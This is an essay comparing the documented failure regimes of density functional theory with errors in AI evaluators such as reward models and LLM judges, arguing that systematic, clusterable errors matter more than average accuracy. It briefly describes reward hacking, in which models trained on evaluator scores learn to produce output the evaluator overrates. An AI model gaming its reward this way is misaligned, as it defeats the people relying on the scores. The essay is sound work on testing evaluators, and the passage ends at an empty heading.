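# What the known failures of density functional theory suggest about finding errors in AI evaluators

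## How density functionals and AI evaluators can be compared

Density functional theory (DFT) is a method for calculating the energy of the electrons in a molecule or solid from their density, which is how much electronic charge there is at each point in space. Chemists and materials scientists use it more than any other method of its kind because it takes little computation and is usually accurate enough. For some classes of molecules and materials, however, the standard formulas give a plausible energy that is badly wrong, and over several decades researchers have learned a good deal about which classes these are. AI evaluators are learned systems that score outputs, mostly those of other AI models. They also take little computation and are usually accurate enough, but they can give a plausible score that is badly wrong. The question is whether the way chemists found the failures of DFT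 can help people find those of AI evaluators.

### What a density functional is

The energy of the electrons determines whether a bond forms, how fast a reaction runs and whether a drug candidate binds to its target. In principle, this energy follows from the Schrödinger equation, but the computation needed to solve that equation grows exponentially with the number of electrons. *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation* (Yang, 2026) quotes an estimate that just writing down the wavefunction (the full joint description of the electrons) for the valence electrons in one small repeating cell of silicon would take about 10^46 complex numbers.

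In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that one can, in principle, do without the wavefunction. The density depends on three coordinates however many electrons there are, and it alone fixes the lowest energy of the system. Mathematicians call a rule that takes a whole function and returns one number a functional, hence the name of the theory. A year later Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham made the idea usable by splitting the energy into parts:

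$$E = T_s + U + V_{nuc} + E_{xc}$$

Here $T_s$ is the kinetic energy of imaginary electrons that do not interact but have the same density as the real ones, $U$ is the ordinary electrical repulsion of the charge cloud with itself, and $V_{nuc}$ is its attraction to the nuclei. The last term, the exchange-correlation energy $E_{xc}$, is whatever remains, which is small but matters a great deal. Programs can calculate the other three terms, but nobody has a usable exact formula for $E_{xc}$. From here on, "functional" has its everyday meaning of an approximate formula for $E_{xc}$, such as PBE or B3LYP.

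The exact functional exists, but there is probably no efficient way to compute it in general. Burke (2012), in *Perspective on density functional theory*, notes that it can be computed for small systems, but that this takes more computation than solving the Schrödinger equation directly. Schuch and Verstraete (2007), in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, proved that an efficient way of computing the exact functional would also efficiently solve every problem in QMA, a class that computer scientists believe to be hard even for quantum computers. Their proof concerns a precision that has to tighten as the system grows, and they add that much looser precision is usually enough in practice. Useful approximations are therefore possible, but there is no guarantee about where a given one will work.

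Chemists rank the approximations on what they call Jacob's ladder. Each rung feeds more information into the formula:

| Rung | What the formula uses | Example | Cost grows with system size N as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | the density at each point | LDA | N³ |
| Gradient-corrected | also how steeply the density changes | PBE | N³ |
| Meta | also the kinetic energy of the electrons at that point | SCAN | N³ |
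| Hybrid | also a share of exchange energy computed from the orbitals | B3LYP | N⁴ |
| Double hybrid | also a correlation term from wavefunction theory | B2PLYP | N⁵ or more |

Functionals on higher rungs are usually more accurate, but not always. *Coupled-cluster molecular properties across the main group that extrapolate beyond training size* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three functionals on 959 small molecules. The double hybrid was the most accurate for most electrical properties but slightly less accurate than B3LYP for energies.

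Many functionals also contain numbers that their designers fitted to data. B3LYP, which became the most popular functional in chemistry, has three. Yang lists the 116 values used in the fit: 56 atomisation energies (the energy needed to pull a molecule apart into atoms), 42 ionisation potentials, 8 proton affinities and 10 atomic energies. According to Burke, fitting often halves the error for systems like the fitted ones but increases it for systems far from them. For example, the correlation part of B3LYP works very well for molecules and fails badly for bulk metals. Classifiers also tend to do worse on data unlike their training data. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Skala, a functional that is itself a neural network, trained on roughly 400,000 accurate energy differences.

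### What chemists check it against

Chemists quote energies in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), where a mole is about 6 × 10²³ copies of a molecule or reaction. Breaking a carbon–carbon single bond takes roughly 80 to 90 kcal/mol. "Chemical accuracy" means an error of no more than 1 kcal/mol. At room temperature, even a 1 kcal/mol error in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of about five.

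To find out whether a functional reaches that mark, chemists compare its result with a reference value, usually from a coupled-cluster calculation. This method works with the wavefunction. It starts from one simple arrangement of the electrons in orbitals and adds corrections in which one, two, then three electrons at a time move into empty orbitals. The standard version, CCSD(T), treats single and double moves in full and estimates the effect of the triples. Adding further terms brings the answer predictably closer to the truth, whereas climbing Jacob's ladder does not. Fajen, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating CCSD(T) on Graphical Processing Units (GPUs)*, explain that some treatment of the triples is necessary for chemical accuracy, and that chemists often call CCSD(T) the gold standard.

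CCSD(T) is limited by its computing time, which rises as the seventh power of system size. Doubling the size of a molecule multiplies the work by 128, compared with 8 for the less demanding rungs of DFT. For a strand of DNA only two nucleotides long, an older program spent 28,000 node-hours on the triples correction. A new program by Fajen and colleagues needs just under eight hours on one machine with eight graphics processors, but a protein is still too large for it.

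CCSD(T) is limited by its reliability as well as its computing time. He and colleagues call it the standard for "single-reference" molecules, in which one arrangement of the electrons dominates. When several arrangements compete, as in many stretched bonds, CCSD(T) becomes doubtful as a reference, and common functionals also have static correlation error. Chemists therefore build their reference sets mostly from small, single-reference molecules and extrapolate to others. The 42,912 molecules that He and colleagues assembled contain at most 24 atoms each.

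### AI evaluators and what stands in for a reference

In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that separate research communities have built much the same tool under different names, a classifier that scores the quality of generated content. The tools differ mostly in how they are used.

A reward model supplies the score that another model trains on. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and fit a score $r$ so that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is

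$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Reinforcement learning then shifts the trained model towards outputs with high $r$. The formula uses only differences in score, so a reward of 3.2 is meaningful only relative to other rewards.

An LLM judge is a general language model with written instructions to grade an answer or pick the better of two. Developers use judges to compare systems, monitor products and filter training data. A verifier only decides whether an answer is correct. Some verifiers are ordinary programs, such as a set of software tests or a proof checker. These are not learned, so they fall outside the term "AI evaluator" and are closer to references. Where no program can decide, developers train a model to check the answer, and that model is subject to the usual doubts about learned graders.

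Researchers can check AI evaluators against several kinds of reference, much as they check density functionals against coupled-cluster calculations. Experts can label the outputs. Some tasks have a checked answer, such as the known solution of a mathematics problem. For others, researchers can wait to see whether a forecast came true or a software patch survived. All of these take far more time or effort per case than running the evaluator, and they are not equally reliable. Gehrmann notes that raters in SEAHORSE, a collection of over 100,000 human judgments of summaries, agreed 73 percent of the time on whether a summary was attributable to its source article. By contrast, two coupled-cluster programs given the same molecule and settings agree to many decimal places.

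Specialised evaluators also show a trade-off similar to the one Burke describes for fitted functionals. On hard pairs of translations from English into Chinese, Gehrmann found that CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, matched the human preference in 86 percent of cases and the much larger GPT-4o in 80 percent. From Chinese into English the order reversed, with 59 percent for CometKiwi and 77 percent for GPT-4o. Both models are now old, but an average over both directions would have hidden the most useful finding, that which model did better depended on the direction of translation.

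### Errors that averaging does not remove

Suppose that experts would give every one of 100 essays a 6 out of 10. Judge A's score is always off by 2 points, and each score is independently and equally likely to be too high or too low. Judge B scores plain essays correctly but adds 1 point to any essay with headings and bullet points. A is less accurate on a single essay, but the typical error in its average score over all 100 is only 2/√100, or 0.2 points, because its random errors mostly cancel. B's error is systematic, so its average score for formatted essays is 1 point too high whether it grades 100 of them or 10,000.

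If only ten of the hundred essays have bullet points, B's mean error is a tenth of a point, which looks excellent in a summary table. But anyone who uses B to choose between a plain essay worth 6.5 and a formatted one worth 6 will get the worse essay every time. The formatted essays form a regime, a class of cases with a common feature that pushes the error in the same direction.

Functionals behave like judge B. According to Burke, the local approximation typically makes molecules too stable by about 1 electronvolt (23 kcal/mol) per bond. If the error were the same for every bond, it would cancel in a reaction that broke two bonds and formed two, but a reaction that only broke one bond would be off by the full 23 kcal/mol.

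The output of a DFT program may not reveal such an error. The program guesses a density, computes the electrical environment that this density creates, solves for a new density and repeats until the density stops changing. This convergence only means that the program has solved the equations for the chosen functional, whether or not that functional suits the material. *How to verify the precision of density-functional-theory implementations* (Bosoni, Beal and colleagues, 2023) uses "precision" for how well different programs reproduce the result that one functional implies, and "accuracy" for how well that result matches experiment. Its reference data for 960 crystals come from two independent programs running the same functional, PBE. Because they share a functional, the two programs can agree almost perfectly and both be wrong about a crystal.

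PBE, for example, systematically underestimates the band gap of a solid, which is the energy needed to lift an electron into a state where it can conduct. *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine learning systems in materials science* (Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and Jablonka, 2025) points out that a model trained on PBE gaps and tested on more PBE gaps scores as highly accurate while reproducing the underestimate.

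Repeatability in an LLM judge corresponds to convergence in a density functional calculation. Five identical verdicts from five runs show only that the verdict is stable. The judge's stated confidence comes from the same network as the verdict, so a feature that distorts one may well distort the other. Agreement between different judges is better evidence, though weaker than it looks. On the SEAHORSE summaries, Gehrmann found that LLM judges matched the human label in 70 to 74 percent of cases, while two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other in 89 percent. If two judges of that accuracy made independent errors on a yes-or-no question, they would agree only about 60 percent of the time. Gehrmann takes the high agreement as a sign that the models rely on similar features. Faulty human labels may explain part of it, given how often the raters disagreed. Either way, the second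 judge adds much less evidence than an independent one would.

### The analogy, and where it may break

No published work seems to compare density functionals with AI evaluators in this way, although a short paper or post could easily have escaped notice. The closest related work is by Alampara and colleagues, who distinguish two kinds of measurement. Representational measurements capture properties that exist whether or not anyone measures them, such as mass. Pragmatic measurements, such as credit scores and school grades, are constructed to serve a decision. Measuring a molecule's energy is representational, while judging an essay's quality is mostly pragmatic. Judging whether a proof is correct is much closer to measuring energy. The analogy should therefore hold best where answers can be checked.

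Users of density functionals and users of AI evaluators should face the same basic problem. They rely on an approximate method because getting a reference answer for every case is impractical, so they have to learn from a limited number of reference comparisons where to trust it. This works only if the errors cluster. In DFT they do, and two faults with known causes, delocalization error and static correlation error, account for a large share of the well-known failures. Whether the errors of AI evaluators fall into so few classes is an open empirical question, and most of the analogy's value depends on the answer. The chemists' approach will have proved useful if testers can sort a modest reference set by suspected regime and use the results to predict failures on new cases better than they could from one overall accuracy figure. It has little to offer if the errors are scattered over thousands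 of small, unrelated classes.

Unlike AI evaluation, DFT rests on an exact theory, and Burke insists that its failures are failures of the approximations. Theorists have proved a number of properties that the exact functional must have. Luise and colleagues build several of them into Skala, including a lower bound on the exchange-correlation energy. When an approximation violates such a property, theorists can often predict where it will go wrong before anyone runs a reference calculation. Nobody has comparable theorems about the ideal grader of essays. There are a few consistency rules, such as that swapping the order of two answers should not change which one wins, but they are much weaker.

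A functional also stays fixed in a way that an AI judge does not. B3LYP has had the same form since the 1990s, and Burke observes that the thousands of papers using it all add information about the same functional. Alampara and colleagues warn that the provider of a commercial model may change the system behind the interface at any time, so a careful map of one judge's errors could be out of date before anyone finishes it. The map would stay useful only if the regimes persist from one model to the next.

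The most serious difference is that a molecule's energy doesn't depend on which functional chemists use to estimate it, whereas a model in training changes in response to its scores. It gradually produces more of whatever the reward model overrates, which researchers call reward hacking. Gehrmann recalls an early case in which developers trained text generators on metrics that counted overlapping words, and the generators learned to write clumsy text that scored highly.

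Chemistry faces some of this pressure too. Anyone who ranks a million candidate materials by computed energy and keeps the top hundred will tend to keep those that errors make look better than they are. Luise and colleagues report that computational screening often sends too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large fraction fail. *Agentic Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Density Functionals* (2026) describes a closer parallel, in which a language model proposes changes to a functional's formula and a program scores each new version on electron densities that are held fixed to save time. As the formulas move away from the starting point, the fixed densities suit them less well, and the paper warns that the search could end up optimising "an increasingly inaccurate surrogate". It proposes periodically redoing the full calculation so that the densities can adjust.

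## Why density functionals fail in identifiable regimes

*Insights into Current Limitations of Density Functional Theory* (Cohen, Mori-Sánchez and Yang, 2008) traced several well-known, seemingly unrelated failures of common functionals to delocalization error, the tendency to spread electrons out too much and to give such states too low an energy. These functionals underestimate reaction barriers and the band gaps of solids. They can also underestimate the energy needed to move an electron from one molecule to a distant one by several electronvolts, and they overestimate how strongly molecules respond to an electric field. The paper traced another group of failures, in broken bonds, transition metals and some insulating solids, to static correlation error. Both errors appear even in molecules so simple that a short argument gives the right answer.

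### One electron and two protons

The simplest molecule, H₂⁺, consists of two protons and one electron. Common functionals describe it well at its normal bond length of about 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), but the computed energy becomes too low as the protons move apart. *Challenges for Density Functional Theory* (Cohen, Mori-Sánchez and Yang, 2011) gives an error of 20 kcal/mol at 2 ångströms for local and gradient-corrected functionals, and the error reaches around 60 kcal/mol when the protons are very far apart.

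At that distance the electron can be on either proton, leaving the other bare, and the total energy is that of one hydrogen atom. Quantum mechanics also allows an equal mixture of the two arrangements, which has the same energy because the protons are too far apart to affect each other. The mixture's density is different, though, with half an electron around each proton. A functional works from the density, so it has to give a hydrogen atom with half an electron exactly half the energy of one with a whole electron.

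A scaling argument shows why common functionals fail to cancel an electron's repulsion with itself. Suppose that the density around a proton is a fraction $q$ of the density in a full hydrogen atom, with the same shape. The kinetic energy and the attraction to the nucleus both shrink in proportion to $q$, as they should. The repulsion of the charge cloud with itself, $U$, is proportional to the square of the charge, so it shrinks as $q^2$. A single electron does not repel itself, so the exchange-correlation energy $E_{xc}$ must cancel $U$ at every $q$ and therefore also scale as $q^2$. But in the local approximation the exchange energy depends on the density to the power 4/3, so it scales as $q^{4/3}$.

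For a whole electron, $U$ and the exchange term nearly cancel. For half an electron, $U$ falls to 0.25 of its full value while the exchange term falls only to 0.40, so the functional subtracts too much. The full $U$ in hydrogen is about 196 kcal/mol, so the excess is 0.15 × 196, or about 29 kcal/mol, for each proton and 58 for the pair. This rough estimate ignores changes in the density's shape, but it accounts for nearly all the error in the full calculation.

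### The straight-line condition

In 1982 John Perdew, Robert Parr, Mel Levy and Jose Balduz proved the general rule. For a system with $N$ electrons plus a fraction $\delta$ of another, the exact energy is

$$E(N+\delta) = (1-\delta)\,E(N) + \delta\,E(N+1)$$

Plotted against the number of electrons, a molecule's exact energy is a series of straight segments that meet at the whole numbers. Hait and Head-Gordon (2018), in *Delocalization errors in density functional theory are essentially quadratic in fractional occupation number*, repeat a proof that needs little more than counting. Take $M$ identical molecules, far apart, each with $N$ electrons, and add $K$ more electrons. If each extra electron goes to a different molecule, the total energy is $(M-K)E(N) + K E(N+1)$. This energy is the same whichever molecules get the extra electrons, so it is also the energy of a mixture of these arrangements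 in which every molecule has $K/M$ of an extra electron. Dividing by $M$ gives the energy per molecule, $E(N+\delta) = (1-\delta)E(N) + \delta E(N+1)$, where $\delta = K/M$.

The proof assumes that the total energy of distant molecules is the sum of their separate energies. It also assumes that each electron added to a system releases less energy than the one before. Cohen and colleagues note that nobody has proved this second assumption for real electrons, though nobody has found a counterexample.

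Common functionals are usually about right at the whole numbers, but between them their curves sag below the straight line. Hait and Head-Gordon studied 47 functionals on systems ranging from a hydrogen atom to a chain of twelve carbon atoms. In nearly every case, their results amount to an error of

$$\Delta E \approx -c\,\delta(1-\delta)$$

where the constant $c$ depends on the functional and the molecule. They had not expected such a simple form, given how differently the functionals work. The clearest exceptions were functionals with little delocalization error to begin with.

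Hartree–Fock, an older method that computes the exchange energy in full from the orbitals and omits correlation, has a negative $c$, and its curve bulges above the line. It keeps electrons too concentrated. Since Hartree–Fock has no self-repulsion, Hait and Head-Gordon conclude that self-repulsion cannot fully explain departures from the line.

An isolated molecule has a whole number of electrons, but several distant copies can share one extra electron. If $n$ copies share it equally, the energy should be the same as if one copy had all of it. The formula above makes the energy of the shared state too low by $n \times c \times \frac{1}{n}(1-\frac{1}{n}) = c(1-\frac{1}{n})$, which is half of $c$ for two copies and two thirds for three. An article by Cohen, Mori-Sánchez and Yang in the *Ψk Newsletter* (2010) explains in the same way why delocalization error grows with the size of the system.

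### How the sag produces familiar failures

Common functionals underestimate the energy barrier for the reaction H + H₂ → H₂ + H, in which a hydrogen atom takes one atom from a hydrogen molecule. At the top of the barrier, one bond is half broken and the other half made, so the electrons are spread over all three atoms, much as in stretched H₂⁺. The functionals give this state too low an energy but do better on the reactants and products, whose electrons are in ordinary bonds. The true barrier is about 9.6 kcal/mol, and even hybrid functionals underestimate it by around 3 kcal/mol, which makes the predicted reaction more than a hundred times too fast at room temperature.

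The band gap is the ionization energy $I$, the energy needed to remove an electron, minus the electron affinity $A$, the energy released by adding one. On the exact plot, the segment just left of $N$ has slope $-I$ and the one just right of it has slope $-A$, so the gap is the change in slope at $N$. DFT programs usually calculate the gap from the slopes on either side of $N$, which for standard functionals are the energies of the highest filled orbital and the lowest empty one. A sagging curve is too flat just left of $N$ and too steep just right of it, so the program underestimates $I$ and overestimates $A$. Both errors make the calculated gap too small.

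For a small molecule, a chemist can notice the problem by also calculating $I$ and $A$ from the total energies at whole numbers of electrons, which are much more accurate. This check does not work in a solid. The Psi-k article explains that an added electron spreads over so many repeating units that the curve becomes almost straight again, but ends at the wrong energy. Both ways of calculating the gap then give the same wrong value.

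Charge can also end up in the wrong place. Suppose that a fraction $\delta$ of an electron moves from atom D to a distant atom B. The exact energy changes by $\delta(I_D - A_B)$, which is positive for any pair of neutral atoms, so no charge should move. With a sagging functional the change is

$$\delta(I_D - A_B) - C\delta(1-\delta)$$

where $C$ is the sum of the constants $c$ for the two atoms. If $C$ is larger than $I_D - A_B$, the lowest energy occurs when part of an electron has moved. For sodium and chlorine, $I_D - A_B$ is only about 1.5 electronvolts. According to Cohen and colleagues' 2011 review, gradient-corrected functionals typically get the slopes for small systems wrong by about 100 kcal/mol, which puts $C$ at between 8 and 9 electronvolts. The formula then predicts that two neutral atoms, however far apart, will exchange about 0.4 of an electron. Hait and Head-Gordon list such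 fractional charges among the known results of pulling polar bonds apart. In simulations of molecular electronics, Cohen and colleagues add, the same fault can move charge between a molecule and its metal contacts and make the device appear to conduct too well.

### Two electrons and two protons

Stretching a hydrogen molecule, H₂, which has one more electron than H₂⁺, exposes static correlation error. Spin is a magnetic property of the electron that takes one of two values, up or down. When the two atoms are far apart, each has one electron, and the two electrons have opposite spins. Swapping the spins gives another arrangement with the same energy. In an equal mixture of the two arrangements, each atom has half a spin-up electron and half a spin-down electron.

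A proof by Cohen, Mori-Sánchez and Yang (2008), in *Fractional Spins and Static Correlation Error in Density Functional Theory*, shows that the exact functional must give such an atom the same energy as a normal one:

$$E[\tfrac{1}{2}\!\uparrow, \tfrac{1}{2}\!\downarrow] = E[1\!\uparrow, 0\!\downarrow]$$

The same holds for any other split between up and down spin. This is the constancy condition, and static correlation error is the amount by which a functional violates it for the equal split.

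Common functionals make the energy of the half-and-half atom much too high. In the true state the two electrons are never on the same atom together, but the density near each proton does not show this directly. It resembles a fainter version of helium's density, and in helium two electrons do share an atom and repel each other. The error is easiest to estimate for Hartree–Fock, whose exchange term cancels the repulsion of each half-electron with itself but not the repulsion between the two halves. That remaining repulsion is half of $U$, or 98 kcal/mol per atom. The estimated error for the pair is therefore 196 kcal/mol, close to the roughly 190 kcal/mol that the full calculation gives.

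The error grows with the number of bonds that break. After H₂, Cohen and colleagues studied molecules with double, triple and sextuple bonds. For the chromium dimer, which has a sextuple bond, neither B3LYP nor Hartree–Fock gave a stable molecule. Chemists often avoid the problem by letting the program put the spin-up electron on one atom and the spin-down electron on the other. This gives a reasonable energy but describes the molecule incorrectly, since real H₂ has no net spin anywhere.

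Some solids have the same difficulty throughout. Nickel oxide is a Mott insulator, a material that does not conduct because repulsion keeps the electrons on their own atoms, but standard calculations describe it as a metal. A pair of widely separated hydrogen atoms is again a good model. A single atom has an ionization energy of 13.6 electronvolts and an electron affinity of 0.75, so the gap between them should be almost 13. But in the stretched molecule the highest filled orbital and the lowest empty one have the same energy and density, so any functional that varies smoothly with the density or the orbitals gives a gap of zero. The entire gap must come from a sudden jump in $E_{xc}$ as the number of electrons passes a whole number. Refitting the parameters of a smooth formula cannot produce this jump.

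Reducing one of the two faults without worsening the other is also hard. The functional PBE0 replaces a quarter of PBE's exchange with Hartree–Fock exchange. According to the 2011 review, this lowers the error for stretched H₂⁺ from 67 to 49 kcal/mol but raises the error for stretched H₂ from 52 to 82. The two errors averaged around 60 for most of the functionals in the review, whatever their type. Mussard and Toulouse (2016), in *Fractional-charge and fractional-spin errors in range-separated density-functional theory*, tried using Hartree–Fock exchange only between distant electrons. The errors for fractional charge became much smaller, but those for fractional spin were larger than with ordinary functionals. The only method they could name that seemed to do well on both was the particle–particle random phase approximation, which is more elaborate and also uses the empty orbitals. A developer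 who tested only on charged fragments would conclude that more Hartree–Fock exchange was always better.

### Interactions that a local formula cannot contain

Two neutral argon atoms attract each other weakly through an effect called dispersion. The electrons in one atom fluctuate, so for a moment one side is slightly negative and the other slightly positive. The electric field of this momentary dipole falls off with distance as $1/R^3$ and induces a matching dipole in the other atom. The interaction energy between the two dipoles has another factor of $1/R^3$, so it is $-C_6/R^6$, where $C_6$ depends on how easily the electrons move.

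A local or gradient-corrected functional calculates its energy point by point and adds up the results:

$$E_{xc} = \int f\big(n(\mathbf{r}), \nabla n(\mathbf{r})\big)\, d\mathbf{r}$$

Here $n$ is the density and $\nabla n$ is its gradient. When the atoms are so far apart that their densities no longer overlap, each point with nonzero density contributes what it would if the other atom were absent. The integral therefore does not depend on $R$, whatever the formula for $f$. At moderate distances the densities overlap slightly, but the overlap decays exponentially with distance and so cannot reproduce $1/R^6$. Hartree–Fock exchange does not supply the missing attraction either.

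This argument settles the behaviour at long range but not at contact, where the densities overlap. In the 2011 review, PBE binds two argon atoms near their normal separation far too strongly, while BLYP, another gradient-corrected functional, does not bind them at all. No one could have predicted from the theory which of the two errors a functional would make. But the theory did give chemists the form of the missing term, and many now add $-C_6/R^6$ for every pair of atoms, reduced at short distances. Choosing $C_6$ is hard because the right value for an atom varies with its bonding.

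Long-range charge-transfer excitations need a different missing term. In these, light moves an electron from a donor molecule to an acceptor some distance away. Chemists usually calculate excitations with an extension called time-dependent DFT. As Maitra (2017), in *Charge Transfer in Time-Dependent Density Functional Theory*, explains, at large separations the exact energy of the lowest such excitation approaches

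$$\Omega = I_D - A_A - \frac{1}{R}$$

in atomic units. Removing the electron from the donor costs $I_D$, adding it to the acceptor returns $A_A$, and the electron and the positive charge it leaves behind attract each other with energy $1/R$. At 10 ångströms this last term is worth 1.4 electronvolts.

The calculation starts from the difference in energy between the donor's filled orbital and the acceptor's empty one, then adds a correction that depends on the product of these two orbitals at each point in space. As the molecules move apart, the product shrinks exponentially, and with a local functional the correction vanishes with it. Only the difference in orbital energies remains, which is too small for the same reason that band gaps are. Leaving out the attraction $-1/R$ makes the result too high, but the error in the orbital energies is larger, and the total can be too low by several electronvolts.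 A hybrid with a share $a$ of Hartree–Fock exchange recovers $-a/R$, so B3LYP, with 20 percent, recovers a fifth of the missing attraction. Functionals that use full Hartree–Fock exchange at long range recover all of it, but the best distance at which to switch varies between systems.

*Progress in Time-Dependent Density-Functional Theory* (2011) points out that some charge-transfer excitations, including one in H₂, cause little trouble. Problems arise when the rest of the density rearranges as the electron moves. A tester who sorted cases by the label "charge transfer" would therefore mix good results with bad ones.

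### What theory adds to benchmarking

By 2010 developers had fitted functionals to about 1,000 chemical systems, most of them ordinary molecules near their normal shapes. The Psi-k article calls the space of possible densities massive by comparison. A functional can have an average error of 3 or 4 kcal/mol on such a collection and still be wrong by 60 kcal/mol on stretched H₂⁺. Adding another thousand ordinary molecules would do little to reveal that error.

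The theory identifies quantities that chemists can vary until the error is too large to miss, such as the length of a bond, the fractional number of electrons, the number of copies of a molecule or the distance between a donor and an acceptor. In the extreme cases, they often don't need a computationally demanding reference calculation because they can deduce the right answer. For example, two distant hydrogen atoms have twice the energy of one. The theory also connects results that a benchmark would list separately, such as the errors for stretched H₂⁺, for a charged pair of C₆₀ molecules and for the band gap of diamond.

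It is less clear how far this amounts to prediction. Chemists knew about low barriers and small band gaps long before 2008, so much of the achievement was to explain old failures. Better evidence comes from a ring of ten carbon atoms called [10]annulene, which can take a twisted shape or a heart shape. In CCSD(T) calculations, the twisted form is more stable by about 6 kcal/mol. With gradient-corrected functionals, the heart, whose electrons are more spread out, is more stable by about 8. In the 2011 review, Cohen and colleagues compared this error across more than two dozen functionals with the error each made for a methane molecule missing a fraction of an electron. No such methane molecule can exist, but a functional's error on it was largely a good guide to its error on [10]annulene, which has no broken bonds and no net charge. PBE did badly on both and B3LYP somewhat better, while CAM-B3LYP,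 which uses more Hartree–Fock exchange at long range, did much better still.

Other cases fit the theory less well. BLYP misjudges the energy released in forming a certain cage-shaped hydrocarbon by around 20 kcal/mol and PBE by around 10, although their curves sag by nearly the same amount. The Psi-k article acknowledges that delocalization error may not be the full explanation. The theory seems better at identifying which molecules' results to distrust than at predicting the size of the error, so chemists still need reference values to measure it.

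### The criterion for AI evaluators

A tester of an AI evaluator therefore needs a feature that can be increased step by step while the correct score stays the same or changes by a known amount. Finding a category of outputs on which the evaluator does badly is not enough. Suppose an LLM judge has instructions to mark solutions to mathematics problems only for correctness. The tester could take a wrong solution and add sentences one at a time, each only repeating what is already there. The mark should not change. This requirement resembles the constancy condition, except that it follows from the marking instructions rather than a theorem. It would be much harder to justify for a judge of essays, because repetition does make an essay worse.

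If the mark rises steadily as the solution gets longer, length is a candidate for the kind of variable that chemists have in fractional charge. It would still have to pass the test that fractional charge passed with [10]annulene. The judges whose marks rise most in the artificial cases should also most overrate long wrong solutions written by real people and models. If they don't, the tester has found little more than a quirk of padded text.

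How an evaluator works may sometimes be enough to reveal a blind spot, as with dispersion. An evaluator that scores each paragraph separately and adds up the scores cannot detect a contradiction between two paragraphs, however well its developers train it. Most LLM judges read the whole text at once, so few of their failures will follow from such a simple argument. Testers have to find out by experiment whether a few variables account for a large share of the other errors.

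## What reference comparisons revealed about density functionals

Chemists discovered most of the failures of density functionals by comparing the functionals' predictions with reference values. These comparisons also showed how large the errors are for ordinary molecules. The results depended heavily on which molecules chemists included and how they averaged the errors.

### From atomisation energies to GMTKN55

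Early reference sets, including the one used to fit B3LYP, consisted mostly of atomisation energies of small molecules, along with the energies involved in adding or removing an electron or a proton. *A look at the density functional theory zoo with the advanced GMTKN55 database* (Goerigk, Hansen and colleagues, 2017) describes a large 2011 comparison that ranked the popular B3LYP last of 23 hybrids for reaction energies. Chemists usually expect the errors in the reactants and products to cancel. In 2017 Rodney Bartlett and co-workers combined 140 atomisation energies into 11,247 reactions and found that the errors sometimes added up instead.

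Goerigk and colleagues built GMTKN55, a collection of 1,505 energy differences in 55 sets, to cover more of chemistry. Eighteen sets cover basic properties and reactions of small molecules, and nine cover larger molecules and isomers, which have the same atoms in different arrangements. Seven cover reaction barriers, and 21 cover noncovalent interactions, the weak attractions between molecules or between distant parts of one molecule. They tested 217 functionals, counting versions with and without a dispersion correction separately, and did not recommend B3LYP. They argue that a functional with similar accuracy on all the sets is more likely to be safe to use on a new problem.

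Liang and Head-Gordon (2025) made the most detailed recent comparison in *Gold-Standard Chemical Database 137 (GSCDB137)*, testing 29 functionals on 137 data sets with 8,377 entries. They updated the older data and added transition metals, vibrational frequencies and the responses of molecules to electric fields.

### Dispersion and the alkanes

S22, a 2006 set of 22 pairs of molecules, including DNA base pairs, made it easy to measure how much dispersion the common functionals were missing. The pairs have an average binding energy of 7.3 kcal/mol, and B3LYP without a correction misses roughly half of it. With a dispersion correction called D4, B3LYP's average error in GSCDB137 is only about 0.4 kcal/mol.

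Tests on alkanes, which are chains of carbon atoms joined by single bonds and surrounded by hydrogen, showed that dispersion matters within molecules and in reactions. Many chemists knew that it held molecules to one another but had thought it too weak to matter in these cases. In 2006 Stefan Grimme compared the straight form of octane with its most compact branched form. In experiments the branched form is more stable by about 2 kcal/mol, but B3LYP predicted that it was less stable by about 8. In the same year Matthew Wodrich, Clémence Corminboeuf and Paul Schleyer reported that B3LYP's errors grew with the size of the alkane. The parts of a compact molecule attract each other at short and medium range, and B3LYP lacks much of this attraction. The resulting error was still slight in the small molecules used to fit B3LYP.

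The D4 correction does not completely solve the problem. On eleven comparisons between alkane isomers with four to eight carbon atoms, B3LYP-D4 is off by 0.8 kcal/mol on average, although the energy differences are typically only 1.8 kcal/mol. The simpler functional revPBE-D4, which is considerably worse than B3LYP-D4 overall, is off by just 0.05 kcal/mol on the same comparisons.

Some developers tried to capture dispersion by fitting a flexible formula to data on weakly bound molecules. The resulting functionals can look right near the normal separation but wrong at long range. *WTMAD-4* (Bryenton and Johnson, 2025) lists the worst cases among 135 functionals with dispersion corrections. MN15L binds pairs of alkanes too strongly, with an average error of 3.9 kcal/mol on binding energies that average 3.4 kcal/mol. BMK instead makes pairs of noble-gas atoms repel each other so strongly that,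 even with a correction, its average error is 1.4 kcal/mol, more than twice the attraction it should reproduce.

A third molecule can also change the attraction between two others, but the dispersion formula in ωB97M-V, the best hybrid in GSCDB137, leaves this effect out. Liang and Head-Gordon noticed high errors on a set of 69 three-molecule clusters and added the missing terms from D4. This reduced the errors on that set by about a third. It also improved results on other molecules, reducing errors for interactions within molecules by about a quarter.

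### Barriers

Reaction barriers are the worst category in GSCDB137 for most gradient-corrected functionals. On its largest barrier set, which has 876 barriers, the average error is about 10 kcal/mol for revPBE-D4, 5.6 for B3LYP-D4 and 1.4 for ωB97M-V. At room temperature, an error of 10 kcal/mol changes the predicted rate by a factor of about 20 million.

Gradient-corrected functionals predict some barriers well, however. For rotation around a single bond, revPBE-D4 is off by only 0.4 kcal/mol, but this is no surprise because those barriers are low. Two other sets allow a fairer comparison because their barriers have similar heights. The barriers are typically 37 kcal/mol for molecules flipping into their mirror images and 39 kcal/mol for protons moving between molecules in small clusters, but the average errors are 1.7 and 9.2 kcal/mol, respectively.

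This is consistent with delocalization error, since moving a proton between molecules stretches bonds, while most flips leave them intact. "Barriers" is too broad a label for this regime, just as "charge transfer" was for excitations. A tester who saw only the category average would distrust revPBE for rotations, where it works well, and underestimate its errors for proton transfers.

### Solids, excitations and metals

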